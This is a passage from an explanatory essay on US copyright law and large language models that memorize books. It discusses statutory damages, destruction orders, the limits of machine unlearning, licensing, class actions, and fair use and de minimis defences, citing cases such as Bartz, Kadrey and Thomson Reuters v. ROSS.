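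Cooper and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may want to protect developers from crushing liability, but don't favour automatic protection for every open-weight model. A developer that deliberately included many copies of particular books in its training data would have a weaker claim to protection.

### Damages

One award of statutory damages covers everything the defendant did to a work in the case. A court can award these damages without proof of the owner's actual loss, if the owner registered the work in time. The Act's usual range is $750 to $30,000 per work. For willful infringement the maximum is $150,000 per work, as JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy* (2025) explains. Meta could therefore owe at most $150,000 in statutory damages for the first Harry Potter book, whether people downloaded the model once or a million times.

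The number of works matters much more. At the maximum rate, damages would be $150 million for a thousand infringed works and $1.5 billion for ten thousand. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' piracy claims in *Bartz*, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. The company had downloaded about seven million books from pirate libraries. If each had been a separate work eligible for the maximum, the total would have been more than $1 trillion, so the maximum is a poor guide to what a defendant actually pays.

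The maximum also requires willfulness, which might be hard to prove for memorization. A developer usually intends to train on a book, but may not know that the model has memorized it.

Statutory damages are counted by work, so distributing more copies of a model doesn't raise the maximum for any one work. This weakens part of Lemley and Cooper's argument that potential damages may be greater for open-weight models because their developers distribute so many copies. Wide distribution could still lead a court to choose a higher figure within the range. It also creates more potential defendants, since a company that downloaded the model could face a claim of its own.

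An owner can instead seek actual damages, which have no fixed maximum and which Cooper and colleagues say can be much higher. But a million downloads of Llama would not mean a million lost sales of *Harry Potter*. Cooper and colleagues think people are unlikely to use a model to pirate a book, because there are easier ways.

Lemley and Cooper warn that damages and destruction orders could threaten the existence of some AI companies if open-weight models turn out to have memorized a particularly large number of books. They add that 200 books and 14 models are too few to tell whether this is the case.

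### Injunctions and destruction

A court can also order an infringer to stop copying or distributing a work, and order infringing copies destroyed. Courts have ordered the destruction of bootleg DVDs, and Cooper and colleagues think they could do the same with models. Plaintiffs have asked for destruction in many cases, including The New York Times's suit against OpenAI.

Lemley and Cooper say there are good equitable reasons to refuse to order a model destroyed. They don't list these reasons, but the comparison with DVDs suggests one. A bootleg DVD contains little except the film, but a model that has memorized a novel also has many non-infringing uses, which would be lost if it were destroyed.

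The order would also work badly against an open-weight model. Meta could delete its own copies of Llama 3.1 70B and stop offering the model, but many other people would still have the file.

### Removing one book from a trained model

A less drastic order would require the developer to remove the novel and keep the rest of the model. Research on how to do this is called machine unlearning. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), which Lemley also co-wrote, argues that developers can't do it cleanly because nobody can find and delete the particular weights that hold a given text.

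The most dependable way to remove a memorized book from a model is to take the book out of the training data and train a new model from scratch. For the largest models, this is often too expensive. Some methods reduce the amount of retraining, but only if the developer trained the original model in a special way, so developers can't apply them afterwards to a model such as Llama 3 405B.

Even a new model may not be free of the work. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but they included people's own photographs of the character, and the model can produce a close likeness of him. A developer that removed *Beloved* from its data would still have the web pages that quote the novel's famous lines. Those quotations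 are unlikely to add up to the whole novel, but the data could also include a second pirated copy that the developer failed to find.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, propose to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that match retraining. Let D be the training data, F the part to forget, such as one novel, and D ∖ F everything else. Exact unlearning then requires that

Unlearn(model trained on D, F) has the same distribution as Train(D ∖ F)

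The condition compares distributions because training is partly random, so two runs on the same data give different weights. In practice, researchers accept an approximate match.

Most methods that researchers call unlearning aim only to make a language model less likely to output certain text, or to make it refuse. Developers often judge success by whether the model fails to reproduce the text when prompted, so a model that refused every request would pass. Yoon and colleagues review experiments in which supposedly forgotten content came back after testers rephrased the prompt, translated it or used a jailbreak. A little further training can also bring it back, and so can quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. People who run open-weight models on small computers routinely quantize them.

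*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also says that studies consistently find that unlearned models leak information they were supposed to forget. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that standard tests overestimate how much a model has forgotten. A model may pass a test on the original text and still be able to reproduce closely related material, such as fan fiction.

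Whether suppression would satisfy a court depends on why the court found a copy. If it found one because the weights encode the novel, a method that only hides the novel would leave the infringing copy in place. If the court applied the functional test, the developer might comply by making the novel very hard to extract. But the developer could fall out of compliance if someone found an easier extraction method, and the research on unlearning suggests that this might not take long.

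Unlearning some facts may also change a model's answers about apparently unrelated ones, and Bogen and colleagues say that these side effects aren't always predictable. Filters have a different problem, because a filter has to recognize Spiderman to block him, so it probably needs training on pictures of him. A filter that blocks a novel would likewise need some record of the novel's text.

### Licensing the memorized works

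A developer could instead try to pay the owners of the works its model has memorized. Lemley and Cooper doubt this is feasible, mainly because the developer would first have to find out which works those are. It can't know before training, and testing every work in the training data afterwards would take an enormous amount of computation.

Testing may be less of an obstacle for books alone than Lemley and Cooper suggest. The 200-book study averaged about three hours per experiment on one processor. At that rate, a thousand processors could test all of Books3 on one model in about a month. A large model would take longer, and a search for near-verbatim text would take many times longer still, but a leading AI company could probably afford it. Their claim that nobody can test every work is more convincing, since Books3 is only a small fraction of Llama's training data.

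A developer that identified the works in its model might still be unable to license them. Pamela Samuelson, whom Lemley and Cooper cite, argues that each book contributes a small and uncertain amount to a model's value, so the cost of reaching a deal with every owner would make licensing infeasible. Owners could also demand more once the model is trained. Someone who learns that it contains their novel could ask for a price close to the cost of retraining the model, which has little to do with what the novel is worth.

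Broader licences might avoid some of these difficulties. If a publisher licensed its whole catalogue before training and agreed that the model may retain parts of it, nobody would need to test those books. In the New York litigation against OpenAI, Copyright Alliance (2026), a group that speaks for copyright owners, argues that robust markets for AI training licences already exist. In an amicus brief to the same court, Sag (2026) argues that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. They may both be right, since a developer can make a deal with a large publisher but not with the owner of every web page. Works outside such deals would still be a problem if the model had memorized them.

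### Class actions

In a class action, a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position. They generally have to show that the members' claims raise common questions and that the members suffered the same kind of injury. Cooper and colleagues think plaintiffs may be unable to show this for memorization, because it varies so much from book to book. Some members of the class could show copying and others couldn't, and courts generally refuse to certify such a class.

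Evidence in the authors' case against OpenAI and Microsoft shows the same unevenness. The authors' expert found 437 verbatim passages, but from only 43 of 212 books, according to Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026). Microsoft's Copilot logs contained no such passages for 202 titles. On this evidence, the copyright owners of about four-fifths of the books would have no verbatim passages to show a court, although a failed extraction doesn't prove that a book is absent from a model.

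Plaintiffs have done better when they complained about how a company acquired the books. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in his *Order on Class Certification* in *Bartz* that it would be "straightforward" to prove the wrong done to the whole class. JURIST reports that he certified the class over Anthropic's objection that the potential damages were enormous. The wrong was downloading from pirate libraries, which was the same for every book and could be proved without examining a model.

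Authors and artists suing Google also rely on a single claim, that the company systematically copied millions of works (Miller, 2026, *Google licensing deals complicate certification of US AI-training case*). *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that, at a hearing in February 2026, the judge questioned whether it would be practical to sort potentially thousands of authors and artists into classes. Google's existing licences for much of the material made the sorting harder.

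An argument from systematic copying doesn't establish what a model has memorized, but plaintiffs could adapt it. Every author's claim raises the same legal question: whether memorized text in a model's weights is a copy. The same experiment measures memorization for every book, and it takes only a few hours of computing. The plaintiffs could ask the court to settle the legal question once, set a memorization threshold, and limit the class to books that exceed it.

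The claim that a model is itself an infringing copy seems the best case for a class action. A class action would work well if a court held that any substantial memorization makes a copy. It would work less well under the functional test, because the parties could argue about how much effort it takes to extract each book. They could also argue about which memorized passages copyright protects.

*Andersen* may provide an early ruling on some of these questions. The artists' claim about the contents of a trained model survived a motion to dismiss in that case. The judge has moved the hearing on class certification and summary judgment to September 29, 2027 (PayAuthors, *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing*, 2026).

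## Defences and proposed changes to the law

A developer whose model contains a copy of a novel might still escape liability. Lemley and Cooper discuss at some length the defences that the copy is too trivial to infringe and that it is a fair use. In a footnote they add that a court might excuse the developer because nobody decided to make the copy.

### Copies too trivial to matter

Courts don't treat copying as infringement if it is *de minimis*, or too small to matter legally, which usually means that the defendant took very little. If a model has memorized one short passage of a novel, its developer could argue that this is too little to infringe.

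Courts also excuse copying that an ordinary observer would hardly notice, even if the defendant copied a whole work. Most of these cases concern art in the background of a film or television programme. Judges consider how long the work is visible, and its focus, lighting, camera angle and prominence. In *Sandoval v. New Line Cinema* (1998), the Second Circuit excused the use of a photographer's pictures on the wall of a set in the thriller *Seven* because viewers could barely make them out. A year earlier, in *Ringgold v. Black Entertainment Television*, it had refused to excuse a sitcom that showed a poster of an artist's quilt. The poster was on screen for less time in total than the photographs, but viewers could see what it was.

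Lemley and Cooper would extend this idea to memorized text that users can't practically get out of a model. If it takes a thousand attempts to extract a work, they say, users probably won't persist, because they can get the same content elsewhere. Filters may also make a thoroughly memorized book hard to extract from a product such as ChatGPT. No court has considered such a case. Lemley and Cooper call the extension logical but cite an empirical study by Jessica Silbey and Samantha Zyontz (2025), who found that the de minimis argument usually fails.

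The extension goes further than the film cases. In those cases, the judge asks whether the film's audience would notice the photograph, but nobody looks at a model's weights. If the law excused every copy that nobody looks at, it would also excuse a hard drive full of pirated films that its owner never plays. A court could avoid that result by excusing only copies that even the person who holds them can't easily use.

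The defence also overlaps with the functional test, under which a work that is hard to extract from the model isn't a copy. The defence would matter mainly if a court rejected that test and treated all memorized text as a copy, or if a book was easy to extract from the bare model but not from the product. In the second case, the defence would help OpenAI more than Meta, since people who download a Llama model can run it without filters.

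### Copies nobody chose to make

Courts generally hold someone directly liable for a copy only if that person's own voluntary conduct caused it, a requirement lawyers call volition. Lemley and Cooper think a court might find no volition in memorization, because no one decided that the model should retain any particular work.

Haviv and colleagues focus instead on the user, arguing that extracting a work from a model takes a further voluntary act by whoever writes the prompt. In support, they cite *Cartoon Network*, the case about the cable company's buffer, in which the court also held that subscribers made the recordings of the programmes they selected. They also cite *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), in which a court held that an internet provider had not caused the copies its system made automatically.

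This is a reasonable argument about who is responsible for a model's output. It works less well for the weights, which exist before anyone writes a prompt. The developer chose the training data and ran the training, and infringement doesn't require an intent to infringe. Music publishers suing Anthropic also allege that it deliberately tried to make its models memorize their lyrics. Authors Alliance reproduces a passage in which the publishers quote an internal company report as saying that models like Claude "memorize A LOT, like a LOT".

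### What courts have decided about fair use

The two rulings that favoured developers, *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, concerned copies made for training. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup considered Anthropic's copies separately according to their purpose. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), he ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, as was scanning purchased books into a permanent digital library, but that filling the library with pirated books was not.

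Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey*, the case against Meta, the same week. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* notes that both judges found that the training was transformative and that the plaintiffs had failed to show market harm.

Neither ruling settles whether a memorized copy is fair use. As Liu and colleagues point out, neither group of authors had evidence that the models' output reproduced their books. But in *Bartz*, Judge Alsup considered each set of copies separately. A court that followed this approach could approve of training and still ask whether the copy left in the weights is fair use.

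In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, by contrast, Bibas (2025) revised his own earlier ruling and rejected ROSS's fair use defence in *Memorandum Opinion*, and the Third Circuit affirmed in September 2026. The dispute was about headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that Westlaw's editors write. Judge Montgomery-Reeves explains that contractors for ROSS wrote about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from court opinions. They used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and ROSS trained its search engine on the memos. The trial court found that ROSS had infringed 2,243 headnotes. The appeals court called ROSS's use of the headnotes "minimally transformative, at best" (quoted in R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion*, 2026).

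ROSS's search engine showed customers only passages from court opinions, which aren't protected by copyright, but ROSS still lost. So a developer can't assume that a copy is fair use merely because no user sees it.

The ruling's implications for chatbots are less clear. Before the appeal was argued, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out that ROSS's AI wasn't generative, that headnotes are relatively uncreative, and that ROSS competed with Westlaw more directly than AI companies compete with the plaintiffs in the larger suits. These differences don't all favour the AI companies, because a novelist has a stronger claim than Thomson Reuters on creativity, though a weaker one on direct competition.

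Commentators disagreed about the ruling. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, made the copyright owners' case for a broad reading. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use.

More rulings may follow soon. In the lyrics case, the publishers asked the court in March 2026 to reject what *Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) calls Anthropic's "core" defence. Anthropic asked for judgment in its own favour. According to PYMNTS, it argued that it had used the lyrics to help Claude understand human language. *Summary judgment trial gets pushed back in Concord Music v. Anthropic* (2026), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, listed filings due between August and November in suits against Suno, OpenAI and NVIDIA, though most of the cases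 on its calendar had already been delayed at least once.

### Fair use for the copy in the model

Lemley and Cooper think that many of the arguments that training is fair use also apply to the memorized copy. If a novel is in a model's weights but the model never outputs it, the copy only influences the new text that the model generates. Its purpose is therefore as transformative as that of training, and its effect on the market for the novel seems similar to that of training.

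Sag argues more generally, in his brief in the New York litigation against OpenAI, that courts have for two decades excused technical copying that doesn't communicate the author's expression to a new audience, unless it causes significant market harm. He also thinks courts should judge whether a use is transformative by a model's output under realistic conditions. That test would presumably give little weight to an experiment in which the researcher has to supply 600 words of a novel to get 40 words back.

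Fair use can cover copies of entire works. Authors Alliance cites Grateful Dead posters reproduced in a history of the band, thumbnails in an image search engine, and complete books in HathiTrust's searchable archive. It adds that a passage on its own doesn't compete with the book.

Lemley and Cooper point out, however, that a developer doesn't usually sell its training dataset, whereas the model is generally a commercial product or the basis of one. That difference has mattered more since *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). The foundation had licensed a magazine to print Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which he had based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Supreme Court held that the purpose and character of this use weighed against the foundation, because the portrait served substantially the same purpose as the photograph and the use was commercial.

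Lemley and Cooper read *Warhol* as presuming that commercial uses are unfair, which seems too strong. The Court said that commerciality isn't decisive and that judges must weigh it against how much the new use differs in purpose from the original. A memorized novel serves a very different purpose from the original if it only helps a model write business emails, but the same purpose if the model prints it for someone to read.

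Liu and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, stress the risk to the market, asking why anyone would pay to get past a paywall if an AI system would deliver the same text. In their view, a developer that fails to secure its model against prompts that elicit such text might lose a fair use defence even if its purpose was transformative.

The argument that the copy stays hidden is strongest for books that the model almost never reproduces. Under the functional test, though, the developer would need a defence not for those books but for one the model reproduces easily, such as *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. It could still argue that its product has filters and that, as Cooper and colleagues believe, hardly anyone would read the novel by extracting it from a model.

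The developer might also argue that some memorization is unavoidable in useful training. Lemley and Cooper agree that eliminating all of it doesn't seem possible. But Llama 1 65B memorized far less of the first Harry Potter book than Llama 3.1 70B did, although Meta had trained both on it. Courts consider whether a defendant took more than its purpose required, and the publisher could cite the older model as evidence that Meta didn't need to retain nearly the whole book. Meta could answer that the older model is also less capable. The comparison can't show how much of the extra memorization the improvement required.

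### Market dilution

A copy usually harms the market for a book by replacing it, as when someone reads a pirated edition instead of buying the book. Under the theory of market dilution, sales lost to a model's output also weigh against fair use, even if that output copies no protected expression. For example, a model trained on romance novels might produce thousands of new ones that leave human novelists with fewer sales.

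Judge Chhabria called market dilution the "potentially winning argument" in *Kadrey*, but said the plaintiffs had barely raised it and had offered no evidence for it. The U.S. Copyright Office endorsed the theory in its 2025 report. Lemley and Cooper list among its supporters the lawyer Jacqueline Charlesworth, who has argued against fair use for generative AI. Authors Alliance describes a study, co-written by Ginsburg, in which readers preferred the output of models fine-tuned on copyrighted books to the work of expert human writers. Such findings could supply some of the evidence missing in *Kadrey*, although readers' preferences in an experiment don't show that authors lost sales.

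Lemley and Cooper reject the dilution theory, writing, "That is not the law." They rely on *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), which concerned a program that let people play PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. The Ninth Circuit accepted that Sony might lose console sales, but called the program a legitimate competitor and held that the copying was fair use. The law professor Edward Lee also criticizes the theory, as does R Street Institute, a think tank, in a piece subtitled "Competition Is Not Infringement". Sag describes dilution as a set of "speculative collective harms" that fit poorly with individual rights, though he allows that some indirect substitution may count in appropriate circumstances.

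Dilution doesn't depend on memorization, since a model that had memorized nothing could still flood the market with new novels. But a finding that the model contains copies could weaken the critics' use of *Connectix*. Connectix copied Sony's software while developing its program, but the finished program contained none of it. If a court finds that Llama contains a novel, Meta can't make the same claim about Llama, at least for that novel.

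### What copyright owners argue

The New York Times argues that a GPT model can itself infringe copyright. It alleges in its complaint that GPT-4 can recite large portions of the newspaper's articles, and that each GPT model "embodies many unauthorized copies or derivatives of Times Works", as quoted by Authors Alliance. Some scholars also hold that weights can be copies, and Lemley and Cooper cite Daniel Gervais and colleagues and, separately, Joshua Yuvaraj for this view.

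The Copyright Alliance concentrates on training in its October 2026 brief in the same litigation. It argues that training isn't transformative, that even a transformative purpose wouldn't settle the fair use question, and that *Warhol* undermines the decisions OpenAI relies on. It also wants courts to give heavy weight to a developer's knowing use of pirated material. It cites licences such as the Associated Press's with OpenAI and The New York Times's with Amazon as evidence that unlicensed training costs owners money. Sag replies that a licence bought to gain access to material or avoid a lawsuit doesn't prove that a broader market exists, and that owners aren't entitled to control markets for transformative uses.

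If courts hold that training infringes copyright, copyright owners may not need to show that the model is a copy. Otherwise, they can still claim that the weights contain a copy of their works. This claim has a practical advantage over one based on outputs, because a publisher can test an open-weight model for its books without knowing how anyone has used the model. To prove infringement by output, the publisher has to find the infringing answers, most of which appear in private conversations.

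### Whether current law already exempts models

Haviv and colleagues say that copyright law regulates the reproduction and distribution of protected expression, "not internal representations or latent influence". They would assess a model by whether its output is substantially similar to a protected work, whether the similarity persists across different prompts, and whether the model would produce something similar if it had never had access to the work.

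This approach can catch infringement that memorization tests miss, such as a recognizable Super Mario in a scene no one has drawn before.

The law professor Oren Bracha reaches a similar conclusion from the purpose of copyright. He argues that copyright protects expression and does not cover the merely physical side of copying. A novel's presence in the weights would then have no legal importance unless the model communicated the novel to someone.

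Lemley and Cooper sympathize, as a matter of policy, with requiring an infringing copy to communicate to the public, but they doubt that current US law requires it. Copyright protects unpublished letters, they note, citing *Salinger v. Random House* (1987), in which the Second Circuit stopped a biographer from publishing a book that drew on J. D. Salinger's letters. They argue that if a work doesn't have to communicate to the public to be protected, an infringing copy shouldn't have to either, because the Copyright Act uses the same definitions for both.

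*Salinger* is weak support for that last step. The biographer was about to sell his book to the public, so the case doesn't show that a copy no one reads can infringe. Lemley and Cooper's appeal to shared definitions is also awkward, because they call the Act incoherent for using the same definition of "fixed" for protection and infringement. They have better evidence in the rulings on unused and unsold copies, such as *Thoroughbred Software v. Dice*.

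They also dispute the claim that memorized text tends to be generic or weakly protected. The study of 200 books gives each side some support, since the models had memorized both stock text and most of several novels.

### Changing the rule

Lemley and Cooper say that, ideally, the law might cover only copies that reach people. They suggest deleting the word "reproduced" from the requirement that a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated" from a copy. They believe this would exclude models but still cover infringing output.

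The deletion probably wouldn't be enough. A copy would still be an object from which a work "can be perceived" with the aid of a machine, and anyone with suitable hardware can perceive the first Harry Potter book by running Llama 3.1 70B. To exclude the model, Congress would have to exempt models expressly or require that someone has actually perceived the work. Requiring actual perception could excuse a warehouse of pirated books that nobody has opened. It could also deny protection to a manuscript in a drawer, unless Congress wrote separate definitions for protection and infringement.

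Lemley and Cooper are wary of asking Congress for any of these changes. They fear that reopening the basic structure of the Copyright Act could make the law worse, given the current makeup of Congress and the power of industry lobbyists.

Courts could make the change instead, since the Act's definitions are unclear enough to leave them some room. Lemley and Cooper see the closest precedent in the buffering cases, where courts declined to treat a few seconds of stored data as a fixed copy. They draw from these cases the broader principle that a brief, intermediate version of a work shouldn't count as a copy if no one can perceive it and it exists only to help deliver an end product. They compare these cases to an April 2026 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, which they describe as holding that streaming doesn't create a copy even though it requires temporary files.

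A model is intermediate in the sense that people want its output, not its weights. But Lemley and Cooper acknowledge that a model isn't short-lived, and the courts in the buffering cases relied on how briefly the data lasted. A judge who applied those cases to a file that can last for decades would be following the policy behind them without the courts' reasoning.

If Congress or the courts adopted a rule based only on output, judges would not have to decide how many attempts count as "relatively little effort", and an open-weight developer would no longer be liable merely because people copy its files. Courts would still have to decide who is responsible for the output.

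That last problem is hardest with open-weight models. If someone downloads Llama and uses it to reproduce a novel, that person made the infringing copy, perhaps at home where the publisher will never find out. The publisher could try to hold Meta responsible for helping, but in *Sony v. Universal* (1984) the Supreme Court refused to hold the maker of a video recorder liable for its customers' copying, because the machine had substantial noninfringing uses. A language model also has many such uses, so an output-only rule might leave the publisher with no practical remedy against a company that distributes a million files from which anyone with the right equipment can recover the book.

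By contrast, Authors Alliance would also protect some of the output. It favours strong protection for private, noncommercial uses of AI, drawing on the law professor Katrina Geddes, who wants ordinary people to have a roughly equal chance to shape their culture. A person could then have a model write a Snoopy story for a child without infringing, though publishing it as a daily comic strip would still require permission. On this view, memorization is useful because people can do more with a model that retains more.
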